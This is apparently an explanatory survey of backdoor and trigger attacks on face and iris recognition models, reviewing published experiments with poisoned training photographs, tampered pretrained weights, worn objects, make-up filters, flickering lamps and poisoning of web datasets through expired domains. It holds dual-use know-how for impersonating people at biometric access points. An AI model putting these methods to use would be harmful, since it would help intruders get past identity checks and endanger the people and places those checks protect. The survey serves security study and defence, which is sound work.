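# Backdoor and Trigger Attacks on Face and Iris Recognition

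## How face and iris recognition work and what a backdoor changes

In a backdoor attack on a biometric system, an attacker tampers with the machine-learning model that identifies people by altering its training images, its training process or its weights (the numbers it learned). The model then works normally on ordinary faces or irises, but it returns a wrong identity the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The trigger can be a small printed square, a sticker or a pair of glasses, and a person who shows it to the camera can pass as someone else.

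*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first backdoor attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern face recognition, to 2017. In his Lausanne doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) knew of no case in which anyone had used backdoored weights outside research, though he thought some might be in circulation unnoticed. A security firm had found about a hundred model files containing hostile program code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. A safer file format blocks such code, which runs when someone loads the file, but it cannot block a backdoor, which is stored among the millions of numbers that make up the model's weights.

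### From the camera to the decision

A face recognition system is usually a chain of several models. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Thales and Inria, describes a typical chain. When an employee walks up to an office door, a camera passes a 640-by-640-pixel picture to the first model, the detector. The detector returns four numbers that mark a box around the face and ten more that locate five landmarks on it, including the eyes. An alignment step, which uses geometry and no learned model, then rotates and scales the face until the eyes lie 30% and 70% of the way across the picture and a third of the way down.

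The second model, the antispoofer, takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and scores it as live or fake to reject printed photographs and replayed videos. If the face passes, a third model, the feature extractor, converts an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Designers train the extractor so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. ArcFace, a common training method, penalises the model unless a wide angle separates different people's embeddings.

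The last step is to compare embeddings. The system stored an embedding of the employee on her first day, which is called enrolment. At the door, it measures the distance between the stored embedding and the new one, and accepts her if the distance does not exceed a threshold. In Unnervik's worked example the threshold is 0.25, so the door would open at a distance of 0.10 and stay shut at 0.70.

A stricter threshold admits fewer strangers but turns away more of the staff. The usual measure of how often a system admits strangers is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Some papers call this the false acceptance rate. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was tightening the rate in its draft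 identity guidelines from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

A given false match rate offers less protection as the number of comparisons grows. At some doors an employee shows a badge first, and the system compares her face only with the record for that badge, which is called verification, or one-to-one matching. At others she shows only her face and the system searches the whole database, which is called identification, or one-to-many matching. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger has a 0.01% chance of matching any single record. Against 5,000 records, if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. In verification, an attacker with a trigger must also claim the right identity, for instance with a stolen badge, while in identification he only needs to show the trigger.

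A closed-set classifier is a simpler design that doesn't compare embeddings. Its last layer has one output for each person on a fixed list, and it returns the name with the highest output. It therefore gives a stranger the name of someone on the list, unless the designers add a rule for rejecting doubtful cases, and it must be retrained to add a person. Open-set recognition, the design with stored embeddings, handles people who were not in the training data, so the operator can add someone by storing one more embedding.

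Deployed face recognition is mostly open-set, but most published backdoor attacks target closed-set classifiers. Both Unnervik and Le Roux and colleagues criticize the literature for this, and the criticism is fair because the two designs give an attacker different targets. In a closed-set classifier, the attacker can tie the trigger directly to a name. An open-set extractor doesn't output names, so the attacker has to tie the trigger to a region of the embedding space and then arrange for somebody's stored embedding to lie there.

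### Iris codes

Iris recognition usually works differently. A camera photographs the eye in near-infrared light, which brings out texture even in dark brown irises, and fixed filters convert the ring around the pupil into a string of bits called the iris code. The system compares two codes by their Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ divided by the number compared. In an example from the *Quick Primer* on the method, the eight-bit fragments 11000100 and 11011100 differ in two places, so their distance is 2/8 = 0.25. Codes from two different eyes disagree on about half of their bits, much as two series of coin tosses would, and codes from the same eye disagree on far fewer. Because heads tilt and eyes rotate in their sockets, the system shifts one code along the other and keeps the best match. John Daugman, who invented the method, encoded 632,500 iris images in 2,048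 bits each and used 200 billion comparisons between them to work out the threshold for a match. His home page, *John Daugman OBE FREng*, puts enrolment in India's national programme at 1.25 billion people.

The filters in this method are fixed in advance, so an attacker has no training data to poison. A backdoor requires a learned model, such as a neural network that classifies iris photographs directly.

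### Teacher and student models

Few organisations train a recognition model from scratch. VGG-Face, a widely used face classifier, was trained on 2.6 million photographs of about 2,600 people, and an ordinary company has neither that many photographs nor the computers to process them. Companies usually use transfer learning instead, which *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes. The company downloads a pretrained model, the teacher, which has N layers. It copies the first N − 1 layers into a new model, the student, and adds a new final layer with one output for each of its employees. It then freezes the first K layers, so their weights don't change, and trains only the remaining N − K on its own photographs.

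In their face experiment, Yao and colleagues used the 16-layer VGG-Face model as the teacher. They froze the first 14 layers and trained the last two, and about 6,000 photographs were enough for the student to learn to recognize 65 new people. This works because the early layers already compute features that help distinguish any faces. Freezing them reduces the data and computing time needed for training.

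The company seldom chooses K itself. The teacher's publisher usually recommends a value, and tutorials from Google and Facebook advised freezing every layer except the last (K = N − 1). The publisher can therefore predict which layers will stay unchanged in the student. The latent backdoor relies on this prediction. An attacker plants it in a teacher to target a person whom only a later student will recognise.

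An open-set extractor needs even less work from its new owner, who can use it without modifying it. Unnervik describes a common supply chain in which one institution collects face images from the web and labels them automatically, a second trains a model on them and publishes it, and a third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and deploys it. The third institution has no part in the steps where tampering is easiest. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST makes the more general point that organisations are more exposed to attacks of this kind the more they rely on pretrained models.

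### The trigger

Yao and colleagues write a triggered image as

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

Here x is the original image and Δ is the trigger pattern. The mask m is a grid the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Their trigger is a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the image. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 4% of that is about 2,007, so the square measures roughly 45 by 45 pixels. Inside the square, m is 1, so if a pixel has brightness 180 and the trigger pattern has brightness 30 there, the result is 0 × 180 + 1 × 30 = 30, and the trigger replaces the picture. Outside the square, where more than 48,000 of the pixels lie, m is 0, so the same values give 1 × 180 + 0 × 30 = 180, and the picture is unchanged.

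Le Roux and colleagues add a transparency setting to the formula, so the trigger can show faintly through the picture. At a setting of 0.3, the same pixel inside the square would be 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 180 = 135. Some triggers fit neither version of the formula. Ageing and smile filters from photo apps, which Unnervik includes in his survey, change each face differently, so no single mask and pattern can describe them. When the trigger is a real object, the camera captures it together with the face, and lighting and angle change the pattern from one picture to the next.

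In the simplest case, the attacker plants the backdoor by stamping the trigger on some of the training photographs and changing their labels to the target's name. Training then proceeds as usual. Guo and colleagues write the training error as a sum of two parts, one for the untouched images and one for the poisoned ones, and training reduces both together. The model uses the untouched images to learn to tell faces apart and the poisoned ones to learn the trigger. The trigger is easy to learn because an identical square always appears with the same name. Le Roux and colleagues observed that matching rates typically rose faster for the backdoored faces than for ordinary identities.

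### Why a test on clean images misses it

A hypothetical company trains its recognition model on 100 photographs of each of its 100 employees, 10,000 in all. An attacker adds 100 photographs of other staff, each containing the trigger and labeled with the finance director's name. The poison rate, the share of training images that the attacker has altered, is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. But half of the images labeled with the director's name are poisoned. Guo and colleagues define both ratios, and a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge how much access an attack requires.

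The company tests its model on 1,000 new photographs, ten of each employee, none with the trigger. The model identifies 970 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 97%. Suppose an untampered model would also have identified 970 correctly. The attacker adds the trigger to the 990 test photographs that show somebody other than the director, and the model returns the director's name for 980 of them. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants, is 980/990, or about 99%.

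The company's test does not measure that second figure. In a photograph without the trigger, the mask is zero everywhere and the formula returns x unchanged. Two models can give the same output on every such photograph and still differ on every triggered one, so the company would have learned no more about the second figure from 100,000 clean photographs than from 1,000. Trying triggers at random is also hopeless, because a square of 45 by 45 pixels in three colours contains 6,075 values, and with 256 levels per value there are about 10^14,630 possible patterns for one position alone.

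Tampering sometimes lowers accuracy. In the face experiment by Yao and colleagues, the student of the tampered teacher reached 91.8% on clean photographs, while a student of a clean teacher reached 97.4%. They call the accuracy of tampered and clean models comparable, but a gap of 5.6 percentage points is large for that description. Still, a company that had downloaded only the tampered teacher would have had no clean result to compare with its own student's 91.8%.

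Attack success rates from different studies may not be directly comparable because the term covers different events. For a closed-set classifier, it is the share of triggered photographs that the classifier labels as the target. For open-set extractors, Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on photographs of two different people and count how often the system accepts the pair as one person. This is effectively a false match rate on triggered pairs, and it can be high while the false match rate on clean pairs stays low. For an antispoofer, they count the triggered fakes that pass as live.

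### Backdoors and other attacks at the same door

Suppose Ruth isn't allowed into an office, but its door opens for Tomas, who works there. She could carry out a presentation attack by holding up a printed photograph of him or playing a video of him on a tablet. Nobody has tampered with the models, and the extractor gives the right answer, since the face shown is his. The antispoofer should stop her.

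She could also show her own face but wear glasses with a printed pattern that pushes her embedding towards his. Her picture is then an adversarial example, which NIST (2025) defines as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's output to the attacker's choice. As before, nobody has tampered with the model. Ruth has little control over how the glasses look, because an optimisation program has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, and the result is often gaudy.

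For a backdoor attack, Ruth or an accomplice must have tampered with the model beforehand, perhaps long before and at another company. In the literature that NIST surveys, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. Tampering with the model lets Ruth choose the trigger, which can be a plain headband that doesn't make her look anything like Tomas. If the door uses an open-set system, Tomas normally has to cooperate and enrol wearing the same headband. Antispoofers are not designed to catch a living face in a headband, although Le Roux and colleagues found in tests of whole pipelines that digital patches often led to rejection at the antispoofing stage.

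The last way in is through the enrolment database. An intruder in the company's network replaces Tomas's stored embedding with Ruth's, and she walks up with her bare face. Every model works as designed, and the system correctly matches two embeddings of Ruth. Tomas can no longer get in, which may give the fraud away. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity, and this is one of those attacks. A closed-set classifier has no stored embedding to replace, because the information it uses to recognise Tomas is in its weights.

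The line between backdoors and adversarial examples is not always clear, because some attackers compute their backdoor triggers, as they would an adversarial example. Yao and colleagues fix the position and shape of a square but use optimisation to set its colours, so that any image with the square produces features like the target's even before the model is retrained. When they used 100 random patterns on a traffic-sign model instead, the attack success rate stayed below 20%. Their method still counts as a backdoor because the attacker then retrains the teacher model's weights to bring those features even closer to the target's.

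## Experiments that poison training photographs with digital triggers

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a company that has replaced its employee badges with face recognition. Someone on the team that collects the training photographs adds a few dozen pictures of his own and labels them with the name of a colleague whose face opens most of the doors. He doesn't know what kind of model the company will train and hasn't seen any of the other photographs.

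The method of stamping a trigger on training images and relabelling them comes from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. According to Pasquini and Böhme's *Trembling triggers* (2020), the BadNets attacker controls the training data and the whole training process. With that control, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues gave their attacker far less control and measured how many photographs the attack would need.

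### A few dozen photographs among 600,000

The experiments used video frames from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, excluding people with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. DeepID, a nine-layer network, was trained on these images as a closed-set classifier. Without poisoning, it correctly identified 97.83% of the test images. An attack counted as a success only if the model assigned the target identity a probability above 0.85.

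Their simplest attack has no separate trigger. The attacker picks one photograph of a face, makes five copies with slight random noise (each pixel value moves by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255) and labels them with the target's name. In ten repetitions, the trained model identified the original photograph and 20 fresh noisy copies as the target every time, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. Five poisoned images is very few, but the test was easy because the copies all look the same to a human. The test doesn't show that the model would also misidentify the same person photographed on another day in different light.

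A trigger that works on anybody's face requires more poisoned training photographs. One version blends a semi-transparent image into each photograph. The attacker can keep this image faint in the training photographs, where someone might notice it, and make it stronger when using the backdoor. With a pattern of random noise, 115 poisoned training photographs at 20% strength produced a success rate of 97.43% on test photographs at 50% strength, but only 53.74% at 20% strength. The pattern covers the entire picture, including the background, so an attacker could not carry it to a camera at a door.

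Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. Their best-known claim, a success rate above 90% from "around 50" poisoned photographs, comes from a test that used 57 photographs and medium-sized purple sunglasses. The attack worked even when the sunglasses appeared at only 20% strength in the training photographs, which made them hard to see. With large black-framed glasses at the same strength, 57 photographs gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and all the glasses passed 90% only when the attacker added 577. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses probably work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Glasses other than the chosen pair never activated the backdoor.

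Fifty-seven photographs out of 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01%. But the average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so 57 extra ones would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name.

Chen and colleagues tested whether starting from a clean pretrained model protects against poisoning. They froze every layer of VGG-Face except the last and trained that one on the poisoned data. This made some triggers harder to plant and at least one much easier. Full-strength sunglasses now needed 230 photographs to pass 90%, and faint ones needed 1,154, but the random-noise pattern needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

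They also ran a small test with real glasses, photographing five friends from five angles in red-framed reading glasses and again in black sunglasses. For each friend in turn, they poisoned the training data with the photographs of the other four and up to 180 digitally edited ones, then tested the model on the friend they had left out. In the sunglasses, two friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in at least one photograph after 200. In the reading glasses, all five passed in at least one of their five photographs after 80 poisoned images. The test shows that real glasses can work as a trigger, but it is too small to show how often. A later study with seven kinds of object gives firmer figures.

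### Computing the trigger from the model

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), the attacker downloads a published model, changes its weights and publishes it again, without needing access to the training photographs. For face recognition, Liu and colleagues used VGG-Face, which recognises 2,622 people, most of them celebrities.

The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape, such as a small square or an Apple logo, and its position. He then finds a neuron (a single unit in the model that outputs a number) that responds strongly to the pixels inside that shape. A program adjusts the colours of those pixels step by step to raise the neuron's value. In one illustration, the value is 0.1 for a plain logo and 10 for the finished, brightly coloured one.

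Next, the attacker needs substitutes for the missing training photographs. A program starts from the average of many faces in an unrelated public collection, which the model matches to person B with a confidence of 0.1. It adjusts the pixels until the confidence reaches 1.0, then does the same for every other person on the model's list. Most of the resulting pictures look nothing like the people they represent, but a model trained with them is about as accurate as one trained with the real photographs.

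Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. He uses each substitute picture twice, once unaltered with B's label and once with the trigger and the label of the target, A. This strengthens the link from the neuron to A's output and weakens other links to that output, so that the model doesn't misidentify ordinary faces as A. The whole attack takes minutes to hours, compared with weeks or months for the original training.

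Liu and colleagues report that an arbitrary logo hardly works as a trigger. It has a small effect on most neurons, so the retraining has to enlarge many weights, which damages the model's normal behaviour. Chen and colleagues did succeed with arbitrary sunglasses, but their attacker added pictures to a training set full of real photographs, which kept the model accurate on ordinary faces.

Liu and colleagues tested the original model on photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, who are not among the people it can identify, and it matched them to other people with low confidence. With the trigger added, the tampered model identified both as the actor A.J. Buckley with high confidence. Across five applications, including face recognition, speech recognition and driving, the attack succeeded on 96.58% of triggered inputs from the original data and 97.15% of triggered inputs from elsewhere.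 It added 2.35% to the errors on clean data.

Pasquini and Böhme separately measured one of the released face models. Its clean accuracy was 75%, three percentage points below that of the untouched model. The trigger worked on 89% of photographs of people the model was trained to recognize and on nearly all of 1,000 photographs of other people. They suggest that the rate is higher for other people because the model has no correct name for them to compete with the trigger's target. An outsider trying to get into a building would normally be in this second group, so the higher rate applies to him.

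### When the trigger differs from the one in training

Most of these tests used the same trigger as in training, pasted in the same place. An attacker at a real door would hold the trigger at a slightly different angle or distance each time. Pasquini and Böhme used the same face model, whose trigger is a semi-transparent square, and altered the square before pasting it onto 2,622 photographs.

Misplacing the trigger square or covering part of it reduced the attack's success rate the most. Shrinking the square reduced the rate much more than enlarging it did, and covering its centre or upper left part had more effect than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. Changes in sharpness had almost no effect, and JPEG compression changed the success rate by only about one percentage point. Some alterations helped the attacker, including stronger contrast and shifting the square towards the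 middle of the picture. The success rate stayed at or above 50% for every alteration too slight for a person to see.

They then had eight volunteers hold a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square succeeded about as often as a digital one in the same position, but the model's confidence was generally lower. This could matter in a system that rejects doubtful matches, such as the one in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which rejected matches with confidence below 0.85. A red frame on the screen also showed the volunteers where to hold the square, and an intruder wouldn't have that help.

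The same study exposes a weakness in how researchers report attack success. For every alteration Pasquini and Böhme tried, the correct answers and the answers naming the target added up to almost 100%, so nearly every mistake named the target. Clean accuracy was 75%, so even with the square completely covered, the model would have named the target for roughly a quarter of the photographs. The effect was stronger in a tampered model that estimates people's ages, which returned the attacker's chosen age group at least 40% of the time with no trigger visible and just under 85% of the time with the trigger in place. An attack success rate therefore means little without the rate for the same photographs without the trigger. A company that checked which wrong names the face recognition model returned, as well as how many, would have had good reason to suspect tampering.

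### Smiles, wrinkles and make-up

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used changes to the face itself as triggers. A border officer can tell a traveller to remove glasses or a printed square, but is unlikely to object to a trigger of this kind. They trained one set of models on ten celebrities and altered the poisoned pictures with filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app. In these models, the filter let only one chosen person pass as the target. For another set, they used photographs of celebrities really smiling or moving some other part of the face, and anyone with that expression was supposed to pass as the target.

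| Trigger in the tests by Sarkar and colleagues | Lower poison rate | Attack success | Higher poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 10% | 70% | 15% | 85% |
| Young-age filter | 10% | 67% | 15% | 95% |
| Make-up filter | 10% | 58% | 15% | 68% |
| Smile filter | 10% | 82% | 15% | 89% |
| Real smile | 33% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 33% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
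| Narrowed eyes | 33% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 33% | 30% | 50% | 80% |

These figures are rough because the researchers had only ten test photographs for each real expression. The drop from 70% to 60% for narrowed eyes is a difference of one photograph. The poison rates of 33% and 50% appear to be shares of the target's own photographs, since Sarkar and colleagues describe 20 poisoned photographs in the training set and about 20 genuine ones of each person.

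These triggers are less reliable than a pasted patch but harder to notice. Sarkar and colleagues measured how much each trigger changed a picture's appearance by computing 64-bit fingerprints, which are similar for pictures that look alike. The fingerprints of filtered faces matched those of the originals on at least 93.75% of the bits, compared with 84.37% for a face with pasted purple sunglasses. The filters also change more than three-quarters of the pixels, differently in each picture, so defences that search for a small fixed pattern are poorly suited to finding them.

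A real smile has a drawback as a trigger that the tests didn't measure. The ordinary training photographs in this scenario showed people without expressions, so any traveller who smiled could be misidentified as the target once the system was in use. The operator would probably notice soon.

In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) aimed for a trigger that looked as natural as a filter and worked as reliably as a patch. They trained a second network, the generator, to repaint faces in the make-up style of a reference photograph, alternating its training with that of the recognition model. At intervals, the attacker adjusts the generator until the latest recognition model's internal features for faces wearing make-up resemble its features for the target, then swaps the new pictures into the training set.

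The make-up succeeded 96.0% of the time on average on 62 people from the PubFig dataset, and 99.8% of the time on 270 people from VGGFace2. A plain BadNets patch did about as well, with 100% and 99.6%, so the advantage of make-up is that it is less conspicuous. Other inconspicuous triggers were less dependable. Slightly warping the picture worked 99.9% of the time on VGGFace2 but only 23.6% on PubFig. The researchers applied all the make-up by computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could reproduce it with real make-up.

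Sun and colleagues write that the attacker can only query the model and poison part of its data, but he also has to fetch the saved model and replace pictures during training. A simpler version with the pictures fixed in advance still averaged 95.4% on the smaller dataset. The 10% poison rate is a harder problem, because anyone who counted the pictures per person would notice the poisoning. All the poisoned pictures carry one person's label, and each of the 270 people has the same number of genuine pictures, so the target would have about 27 poisoned pictures for every genuine one.

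### What the tests have in common

All these models are closed-set classifiers, so the results don't carry over directly to open-set systems. Some of the models also cover very few people. A model trained on ten people would pick the target 10% of the time by chance, so a success rate of 30% or 40% in *FaceHack* is weak evidence of a working backdoor.

Only Chen and colleagues, with five friends, and Pasquini and Böhme, with eight volunteers, photographed people showing a trigger. Neither group ran an antispoofer before the recognition model. The smiles used as triggers in *FaceHack* were real, but they came from existing celebrity photographs.

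### How poisoned photographs could reach a training set

One objection to most of this work is that attackers rarely have access to training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) largely accept this objection to earlier research. They observe that a vast literature assumes the attacker can alter the dataset, and they know of no real attack on a dataset collected from the web. In the slides of a talk with the same title, Carlini (2023) contrasted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning with almost no "real" attacks.

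Carlini and colleagues describe how an attacker can get poisoned pictures into a training dataset. For reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, many publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses with labels, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone who buys an expired domain name can choose which pictures later users download from it.

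They checked ten such datasets in 2022. The three oldest, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, contain faces labeled with people's names. Depending on the dataset, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, and older datasets were generally easier to poison. In VGG Face, which was used to train the VGG-Face model, 3.70% of the images were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.17% of the dataset's images.

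In VGG Face, 0.17% of the 2.6 million images is about 4,400, far more than the 57 that Chen and colleagues needed. The buyer can change the pictures but not the names on the list, which still allows false labels. If an address is listed under A.J. Buckley, he can put up a photograph of somebody else wearing the trigger, and it will be falsely labeled as Buckley. Choosing a target is harder, because 4,400 pictures average fewer than two for each of the 2,622 people in the dataset. An attacker would need a celebrity whose photographs are concentrated on a few cheap domains, such as an abandoned fan site, and a total for the whole dataset doesn't show whether there is one.

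The publisher can prevent this attack by listing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file, beside each picture's address, so that the user's software rejects any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added this check after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or saved again.

The objection therefore applies strongly to an outsider who wants to impersonate one particular person by poisoning a public dataset. It applies much less to an employee who collects the photographs or a contractor who trains the model, and not at all to the attack by Liu and colleagues, which needs only a downloaded model. All these attackers must still choose a target the model is trained to recognize. The finance director of an ordinary company isn't in VGG Face, so an attacker couldn't use any of these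 methods to plant a backdoor aimed at her before the company added her photographs.

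## Trials with real objects worn on the face

Real sunglasses slip down the nose, catch the light and look different from every angle, while sunglasses pasted into a photo barely change. To test whether backdoors still work under these conditions, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos, one outlined and one filled in. They took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors, 535 without any of the objects and 2,670 with one of them. The earlier trial of real glasses by Chen and colleagues had five people.

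### Seven objects, ten people

The attacker in this study can add photographs to the training set and choose their labels, but doesn't control the training or know the model's weights. He photographs people wearing the object and labels the pictures with the target's name. Wenger and colleagues trained a closed-set classifier on the poisoned data by transfer learning, retraining the last two layers of a teacher model pretrained on the VGGFace celebrity photographs. They repeated this with VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50, and made each volunteer the target in turn.

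The table gives the average attack success rate at a poison rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets. Models without a backdoor correctly identified 99% to 100% of the clean test photographs.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
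| Outlined tattoo | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Chance is about 10% with ten people on the list, so even the earrings had some effect. Wenger and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate above 90% for every object except the earrings. That is true of VGG16 and ResNet50, but the white tape reached only 81% on DenseNet. They also state that the backdoor has a negligible effect on clean accuracy. This fits the sunglasses better than the stickers and tattoos, which lowered clean accuracy by between 7 and 10 percentage points on two of the three models.

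Wenger and colleagues report that the attack needs poisoned photographs to make up 15% to 25% of the training data. They trained on 80% of their clean photographs, or 428, about 43 per person. Reaching 25% therefore means adding about 143 photographs of people wearing the object, all labeled with the target's name. The target would then have more than four times as many training photographs as anybody else, and most would show other people. Even 15% requires adding about 76. A company that looked through the target employee's folder would find them at once.

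The test photographs show the same ten volunteers who wore the object in the poisoned training photographs. The trial therefore measures how well the attack works for people the attacker has already added to the training set wearing the trigger. This matches an attack by a dishonest employee, who can supply pictures of himself, but it doesn't show how often a stranger would succeed by putting on the same bandana. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, left the tested person out of the poisoned data, and their results with real glasses were less consistent.

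### Why earrings fail

The earrings were difficult to use at any poison rate. On VGG16, their success rate reached only 80% when 40% of the training data was poisoned, and by then clean accuracy had fallen to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked well, so size doesn't explain the difference. Wenger and colleagues suspected the earrings' position. Using heat maps of the parts of each picture that contributed most to the model's output, they found that a model trained with the earrings still relied mainly on the middle of the face.

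They then used digital editing to move the earring and trained three models for each position. The success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. On VGG16, an earring pasted in the middle of the face had a 99% success rate and left clean accuracy at 100%, while one at the ear had a 69% success rate and left clean accuracy at 91%. When they moved the other objects down to the neck, the bandana's success rate fell from 98% to 72% and the sunglasses' from 99% to 81%.

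Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are off the face, whatever the object, but their figures for the other two models support a narrower conclusion. On DenseNet, sunglasses succeeded 100% of the time at the neck and 95% on the face, and the bandana's success rate fell by only three points when it was moved off the face. But moving these two objects off the face always reduced clean accuracy, which fell to 64% for the bandana on DenseNet and 66% on ResNet50.

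This is probably because the model has to fit the false labels. If it makes little use of the area where the object is, it learns to connect some feature of the wearers' faces with the target's name instead. It then gives that name to people who aren't wearing the object, and Wenger and colleagues found that most of the errors on clean photographs did name the target. The 85% for earrings on DenseNet is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the same model misidentified 37% of clean photographs. If most of those errors also named the target, the earring itself added far less than the comparison with 10% suggests. An operator would also be unlikely to use a model that misidentified a third of the staff.

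### Attackers with less control

An attacker who collects only some of a dataset's pictures can't poison everyone's photographs. To test this case, Wenger and colleagues combined photographs of their ten volunteers with those of 65 public figures from the PubFig dataset and poisoned only the volunteers' share, again at 25%. The target was a randomly chosen public figure, and they trained five models per object. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the sunglasses, 99% with the filled-in tattoo, 98% with the bandana, 97% with the outlined tattoo, 85% with the dot stickers and 68% with the white tape. This is stronger evidence than the main experiment, because a random guess among 75 people would pick the target only about 1% of the time and none of the people wearing the object was the target. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for the sunglasses and the bandana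 stayed above 95%, although the researchers retrained the last five layers for these tests instead of the last two.

An insider may not need to photograph anyone wearing the object to prepare the poisoned pictures, and could buy the object later. Wenger and colleagues photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto ordinary pictures of faces. They trained models on these edited pictures and tested them on photographs of volunteers wearing the real objects. Averaged over five targets, the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones did.

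### Camera faults and video

A door camera may be out of focus or compress its pictures heavily. Wenger and colleagues imitated these faults by blurring, compressing and adding noise to the test photographs, without changing the models. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, still activated the backdoor even when the distortion noticeably reduced clean accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, the attack's success rate and the clean accuracy fell together, so pictures too poor to activate the backdoor were often too poor for normal recognition.

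They also filmed some of the volunteers wearing the bandana, with a different phone and in a place that did not appear in the training photographs. A face detector extracted stills from the video, and the model classified 95% of them as the target. This test is closer to conditions at a real entrance than a test on photographs, but it was small, used only one object, and again filmed people who were in the training set.

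### Other people's hats

Unlike a pasted square with a strange pattern, a bandana might appear by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often these activated the bandana backdoor. More than half of the accessories did so over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among the most frequent. In an office with such a model, somebody in a woolly hat would soon be misidentified, and the operator might investigate.

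The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This selectivity depended partly on who else was in the training set. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the model had learned that glasses alone don't identify the target. When the researchers removed those three and retrained the model, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

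An attacker can deliberately train a model to ignore most objects that resemble the trigger. Wenger and colleagues did this by adding correctly labeled photographs of volunteers wearing five other bandanas. False activations became much rarer but didn't disappear, and the attacker has to supply even more photographs.

### Coloured light

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a flickering lamp as the trigger rather than an object worn on the face. The lamp flickers several hundred times a second, which looks steady to a person because the eye doesn't notice flicker much above 70 times a second. Phone cameras commonly read their sensors one line at a time, so they record some lines while the lamp is on and others while it is off, which leaves stripes in the picture.

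The simulated camera in this study starts a new line every 1/75,000 of a second. The red light flickers 446 times a second, so its stripes repeat about every 168 lines (75,000/446). The green and blue lights flicker 232 and 220 times a second, so their stripes repeat about every 323 and 341 lines. Together they cover the face with coloured bands. A search program chose the flicker rates by adding simulated stripes to pairs of photographs of different people. It looked for settings that made the model accept as many pairs as possible as the same person while a face detector could still find the faces.

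The attacker installs a lamp in the room where the victim will enrol. Its light puts stripes on the victim's reference picture, which is stored under the victim's own name. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp to be recognised as the victim. This attack doesn't need the willing accomplice that a backdoor in an open-set system normally requires.

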